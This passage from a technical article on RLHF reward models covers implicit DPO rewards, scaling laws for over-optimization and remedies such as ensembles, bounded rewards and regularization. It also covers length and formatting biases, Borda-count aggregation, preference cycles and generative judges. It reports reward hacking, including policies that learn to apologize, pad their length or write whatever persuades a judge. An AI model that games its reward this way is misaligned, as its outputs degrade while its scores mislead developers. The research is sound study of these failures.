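The reproduction team suggested that a linear head is easier to train because a small change in its weights can change the score a lot. With the team's β of 0.05, DPO produces a reward gap of 1 only when the chosen response's log ratio exceeds the rejected one's by 20, which means changing the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 485 million, spread over many tokens. Other causes the team suspected were β itself and DPO's use of every token in its loss, while the ordinary loss uses only the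 EOS token.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap mainly to wording. They analyse one training step on one pair, with the network's hidden states frozen. The explicit reward of a new response then changes by

step size × (1 − σ(Δ)) × h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

where Δ is the current score gap and each h is the hidden state at the end of a response. The reward rises if the new response's hidden state is more like that of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. Since hidden states reflect meaning, a paraphrase of the chosen response should gain reward too.

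The implicit reward also depends on which exact tokens the responses share. Suppose training makes "ten" more probable after "Boil it for". The probabilities must add up to 1, so other options, including "10", become less probable. "Boil it for 10 minutes" can therefore lose reward even though it means the same as "Boil it for ten minutes".

To test this, the researchers used prompts that ask whether a language model agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing responses, labeled as chosen, and four disagreeing responses, labeled as rejected, then trained both kinds of reward model from four small language models. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had reversed the implicit models' preferences for the new wording.

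Tests on ordinary preference data gave less extreme results. These are average accuracies for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
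| Maths | Maths with different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row is an exception, with implicit models trained on chat scoring ten points higher than explicit ones on maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Reliance on wording explains why implicit rewards fail on new phrasings, but it doesn't make them worse on every kind of new data. The explicit models also had wider gaps between scores relative to their overall spread, which should speed up reinforcement learning.

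Razin and colleagues found evidence against another common explanation, that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They tested it on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it couldn't generate a single correct route. It only has to make correct routes more probable relative to the reference model, so they can remain extremely improbable.

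They also trained explicit models on the hidden states at all the tokens, and implicit models without a reference model. Neither change accounted for the gap. This counts against the reproduction team's suspicion that using every token in the loss causes the problem.

### Training the running total

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that implicit rewards can rely on superficial cues, but they attribute this to the training method rather than to the log ratio itself. They argue that training uses only the total for a complete response, while reinforcement learning uses the parts of that total. They therefore take the running total at every token, divide it by the number of tokens so far, and train this average to predict whether the final answer will be correct. The label is the same at every token, as in an outcome reward model, and a margin pushes the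 scores of successful and unsuccessful solutions apart.

With a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and labels from answer checks, the method scored 39.1 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a maths solution. A DPO model scored 27.8, and a model trained on the same kind of correctness labels but only on complete totals scored 25.4. In GRPO, the policy's average accuracy was 16.3% with the new scores and 14.0% with DPO terms. These results support training the parts that the software will later use. But all three reward models are implicit, so the results don't show that the method closes the gap with a linear head.

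A token's reward in this method is the change in the running total before it is divided by the number of tokens, so the reward can disagree with the success score. Suppose the total is 2.0 after two tokens and 2.4 after three. The third token gets a reward of 0.4, but the average per token falls from 1.0 to 0.8, and the success score falls from 73% to 69%. Gao and colleagues therefore treat the reward as a local training signal, not as a change in the probability of success, and use it alongside the answer checker's verdict on the complete solution.

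## Where a single learned preference score fails

In *over-optimization*, also known as reward hacking, a policy earns rising scores while its responses get worse. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept apologizing, and training collapsed. Other failures exist before reinforcement learning starts, because one number per response can't represent the preferences of groups that disagree in opposite directions, or preferences that form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

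### How over-optimization develops

Tracking real quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and used most of them to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized responses against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

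The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, these curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization reduces it. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gold score of 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. Picking the best of 22,000 lowers the gold score to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 responses, and the curve then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

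Larger proxies had a smaller β. In the example, halving β would double the peak. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, in that the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy was about the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on the training settings.

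Random errors alone wouldn't make quality fall. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error follow bell curves with the same spread. A response that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points above average in true quality. Selecting for higher scores still improves quality, but only by half as much as the score rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep favouring length beyond the point where it helps.

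They found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the possible gain in true quality:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among responses, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The formula comes from a selection problem. The best of n random draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so the data can't support a better choice than the best of those 2M.

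To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score closely followed a straight line in √log M, which grows by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for √log M), so the slow growth is more certain than the square root. A team with ten times as much data can let the policy drift only slightly further. The experiments selected and reweighted responses from a fixed policy, so they didn't test the formula on a policy that changes during reinforcement learning.

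### Remedies for over-optimization

Developers can collect new comparisons of the latest policy's responses and retrain the reward model, as Meta did for *Llama 2*. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this using a gold model in place of human labelers. Over-optimization tended to decrease with each round, and training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked much better than using only the latest. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. The policy had 410 million parameters, so the number of rounds needed may differ for larger models.

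A more targeted approach is to search for the reward model's mistakes. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a policy to write poor, unusual responses that a reward model still scores highly, then add those responses to the reward model's training data. The search found such responses even for Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model.

An *ensemble* scores each response with several reward models and combines the results, for example by taking the lowest score. If three models give one response 5, 4 and −2 and another 2, 2 and 1.5, the first has a higher average but a lower minimum. The wide spread in the first response's scores is a sign that at least one model may be wrong. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles with a gold model and found that they help reduce overoptimization.

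The protection fails when the models make the same mistake. If all three overrate long answers, the lowest score is also too high. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles generalized better when their members were pretrained separately than when only the fine-tuning differed. But even the members of these more varied ensembles shared some errors, which policies still exploited. Running several reward models also takes more computation. Averaging their weights into a single network avoids this, and *UMM-RM* (2025) lists it among the established remedies.

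**Regularization.** Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, looked for a cause inside the reward model. The score is the product of the head's weights and the hidden state, so it can become extreme if either grows. In their runs, the overall size of the head's weights stayed close to 1, while the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses moved further apart, by increasingly uneven amounts. They added a penalty to the loss:

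loss = pairwise loss + λ × (average of all scores in the batch)²

TRL's centring penalty is similar but applies to each pair separately. The gradient of Hong and colleagues' penalty is the same for every score in the batch, whatever the score's size. This casts doubt on their explanation that the penalty helps by pushing hardest on extreme scores.

With ArmoRM as the gold model, a policy trained against the ordinary reward model stopped improving in the second half of training, while one trained against the reward model regularized with the penalty kept improving. In a further test with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the main benefit of regularization was that responses were 39% shorter. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for the ordinary reward model.

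**Bounded rewards.** The reward model can also stay as it is while the software limits what the policy can earn from it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use

reward = σ(score of the response − score of a reference response)

where the reference response comes from the model before reinforcement learning. The result is the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer the new response, so it lies between 0 and 1, and the arbitrary offset for each prompt cancels out. If the reference response scores −0.3, raising a response's score from −0.3 to 1.2 increases the reward from 0.5 to 0.82. Raising it from 5 to 9 adds only 0.005, so the policy has little to gain from pushing scores to extremes.

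They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy with PPO and several versions of the reward. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, compared the results with responses from the policy's starting point. The win rates include a correction for length:

| Reward | Win rate | Length relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3.4 |
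| Score standardized with the running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 3.5 |
| Five reward models averaged into one | 60.7% | 1.2 |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1 by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| Logistic function of the difference | 70.8% | 1.3 |

Clipping also limits the reward, yet it failed completely, so a limit alone isn't enough. The raw score did so badly partly because the KL penalty was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.005. In the same set-up, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. The figures come from the end of training, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method hardly improves the best policy found during training. Its main advantage is that developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

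On another dataset, training on raw scores made policies with 8 and 9 billion parameters collapse, but a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy improved steadily with either reward. The difference between the two rewards was also smaller under GRPO, which has no critic that extreme rewards could destabilize.

### Length, style and formatting

A reward model can learn any feature that correlates with being chosen, even if it isn't the reason for the choice. If thorough answers usually win and are usually long, rewarding length lowers the loss. The policy can then raise its score by adding words without adding information. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the failed policies wrote responses two to four times as long as they did at the start.

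In the hard pairs of the RM-Bench benchmark, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and in the easy pairs, the right answer does. Hong and colleagues' ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model was right less than half the time on hard pairs:

| Strength of the penalty (λ) | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary loss) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
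| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The penalty improved accuracy on hard pairs and reduced it on easy ones by about as much. We would expect this if the network relied less on style but did not get better at judging content. The penalty can still be worth using, because accuracy on hard pairs best predicts the trained policy's quality, according to earlier evidence that Hong and colleagues cite.

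Small changes in formatting can greatly change a reward model's score. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. A 2-billion-parameter reward model gave "LOVE" a score of 4.56, and gave the same word between double asterisks, a common code for bold type, 9.05. By the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores predict that 99% of people would prefer the version with asterisks.

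Training reward models to give paraphrases similar scores is a partial remedy. In *reWordBench* (2025), this roughly halved the accuracy lost to rewording on a set of difficult chat questions, and it also helped with kinds of changes that weren't in the training. Policies trained with the new reward model won up to 59% of comparisons with policies trained in the standard way.

Removing the effect of length from the score is hard. ODIN trains one output for length and another for quality, then uses only the quality output. In Fu and colleagues' test, the policy trained with ODIN still wrote responses four times as long as at the start of training and won none of its comparisons.

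### Scoring every possible one-token answer

The "LOVE" score comes from a test in which Christian and colleagues gave ten public reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer. The vocabularies have about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including word fragments and pieces of computer code.

The models' average scores ranged from −30.4 to 16.6, and their rankings of words differed too. One developer's 2-billion-parameter model, based on Gemma, ranked words such as "love" and "wonder" highest, while the same developer's 3-billion-parameter model, based on Llama, ranked "freedom" first.

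The researchers also had the reward models rank thousands of things, people and concepts that visitors to a website had compared in pairs. The rank correlations imply that two reward models put about 78% of pairs in the same order, and that a reward model agreed with the human ranking on about 65%. Some disagreement with the human ranking is expected, because the visitors weren't a representative sample and saw pictures that the reward models didn't. The disagreement between reward models is harder to explain, since all ten did well on the same benchmark.

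Some of the errors could cause harm. The website's visitors ranked "Black people" around 203rd, but the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups appear mostly in rejected examples in safety data, so the reward models learned to give the names themselves low scores.

A reward model's scores also depend on the language model it was built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models based on Llama favour words about agency, such as individual freedom and achievement, while those based on Gemma favour words about communion, such as love and connection. The underlying language models showed the same leanings before any preference training.

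Each number in these results is the score of a complete one-token answer, not a general value for that word or the prefix score the same token would get in the middle of a longer response. The scores also depend on the prompt. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, though a few tokens, such as the rare word "sonder", scored well on both questions. A list of good and bad words taken from one prompt and one reward model would therefore be unreliable for any other prompt or model.

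### When groups of people disagree

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as random variation around one shared set of scores. But people often disagree because they have different needs or follow different instructions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for information that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input. The paper proves that, with hidden context, pairwise training ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that adds up how often each option beats each of the others.

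Suppose 55% of people rank response A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A. These are the shares of people who prefer the response in each row to the one in each column:

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest total and gets the highest score. B's best-fitting score is 0.53 higher than A's, so the reward model predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, although only 45% do.

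Training stops when the gradient is zero, which happens when each response's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. Raising a response's score raises its predicted total, so a response with more actual wins must end up with a higher score. This proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two responses, and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. A real network and dataset meet these conditions only roughly. The choice of pairs can even reverse the result, since A would score 0.2 higher than B if people compared only those two.

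B may well be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 45% rank A last. The Borda count is harder to defend when a minority cares much more than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer answers that omit the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If omitting it benefits 80% of users by 1 point and harms the other 20% by 10 points, the average user loses 1.2 points. But 80% of the comparisons favour the answer that omits it, so that answer gets the higher score.

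A voting rule also gives labelers a reason to vote tactically. In the table, supporters of A could claim to prefer C to B. C would then beat B in 55% of comparisons, B's total would fall to 0.90, and A would come first.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to output a range of possible scores for each response. They tested this on Anthropic's data, where some labelers judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, and the method detected the mix of goals. Using a score from the low end of each range also made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around safety training. The range shows where people disagree, but developers still have to decide whose preference should count.

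### Preferences that form a cycle

A single score per response can only represent transitive preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer C to A. To match these majorities, A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit gives A and B the same score and puts C 0.41 above them. It predicts that 60% of people prefer C to B, when 60% prefer B to C.

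A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's are consistent. If three equal groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. More data or a larger network can't solve the problem, because one number per response can't represent a cycle.

A *pairwise preference model* avoids this problem by reading the prompt and both responses together and returning the probability that people prefer the first. It can represent the example's preference rates of 70%, 60% and 80% without contradiction. No single response is best in that case, so training needs a different goal. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, which uses such a model, looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Without a KL penalty, that policy in the example gives A one-sixth of the time, B half the time and C one-third of the time. Against this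 mixture, A, B and C each win exactly 50% of the time.

An ordinary reward model scores ten responses in ten runs, but a pairwise model needs 45 runs to compare every pair. If its answer depends on which response comes first, running each pair in both orders raises this to 90. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how common strong cycles are, which most preference datasets can't show.

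### Whether a score at every token helps

Reward redistribution, which divides the end score among tokens, fixes none of these errors. Suppose an apology adds 2 points to a response's end score, though people don't value it. The token rewards still include those 2 points after redistribution, and if the method assigns them to the words of the apology, training reinforces apologizing even more directly. Redistribution also leaves the order of complete responses unchanged, so B still scores above A in the Borda example, and still no set of scores can represent the cycle.

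Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a useful test because its implicit reward is a sum of per-token terms. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods also over-optimize. Win rates judged by GPT-4 follow the same curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning. Correcting the training objective for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but it didn't stop win rates from declining and may have made the decline worse.

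Finer-grained scores can help if they come from finer-grained judgments, such as the step labels used to train process reward models. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) lists fine-grained reward models among the proposed remedies for over-optimization, because they enrich the reward signal. A second output derived from the same whole-response labels adds no such information.

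Per-token scores may help to find a shortcut, for instance if they jump at every apology. But the model was not trained to score prefixes, so these scores can also jump for other reasons, such as the text nearing its end. Deleting the apology and scoring the whole response again is a better test because it uses only end-of-sequence scores.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A *generative judge* writes an assessment before it gives a score or picks a response. It can redo a calculation, check each instruction in turn or follow a written scoring guide, and people can read its reasons. An ordinary reward model has to compute its score in one pass through the network. The judge takes longer, because a 500-token assessment requires 500 sequential steps.

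So far, judges are not generally more accurate than reward models. On RewardBench 2, the judge in *Skill-RM* beat the Skywork reward model's average only with scoring guides and extra checks, and the judge in *Support Vector Rubrics* beat Skywork on precise instructions but not on safety. Judges' advantage seems clearest when a response has to meet explicit conditions.

Judges can also agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other. Two researchers on Fu and colleagues' team labelled 200 comparisons, agreeing with each other 78% of the time and with the judge, GPT-5-nano, about 75% of the time. The team had the judge read every pair in both orders, because judges can favour a response for its position. Hong and colleagues describe a preference for long answers as a chronic problem in judges too, so replacing a reward model with a judge doesn't remove that bias.

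Written reasoning does not prevent over-optimization either, as the collapsed policy in *R-Align* showed. A policy can learn to write what persuades a judge, just as it can learn to write what raises a reward model's score.

Whether a judge can represent disagreement or cycles depends more on the form of its output than on its reasoning. A judge that gives each response one grade can't represent a cycle either, but one that compares two responses can. A scoring guide can also state the missing context. For the college chatbot, it could require answers to mention the Pell Grant whenever a student might qualify, even if most users would rather not read about it.
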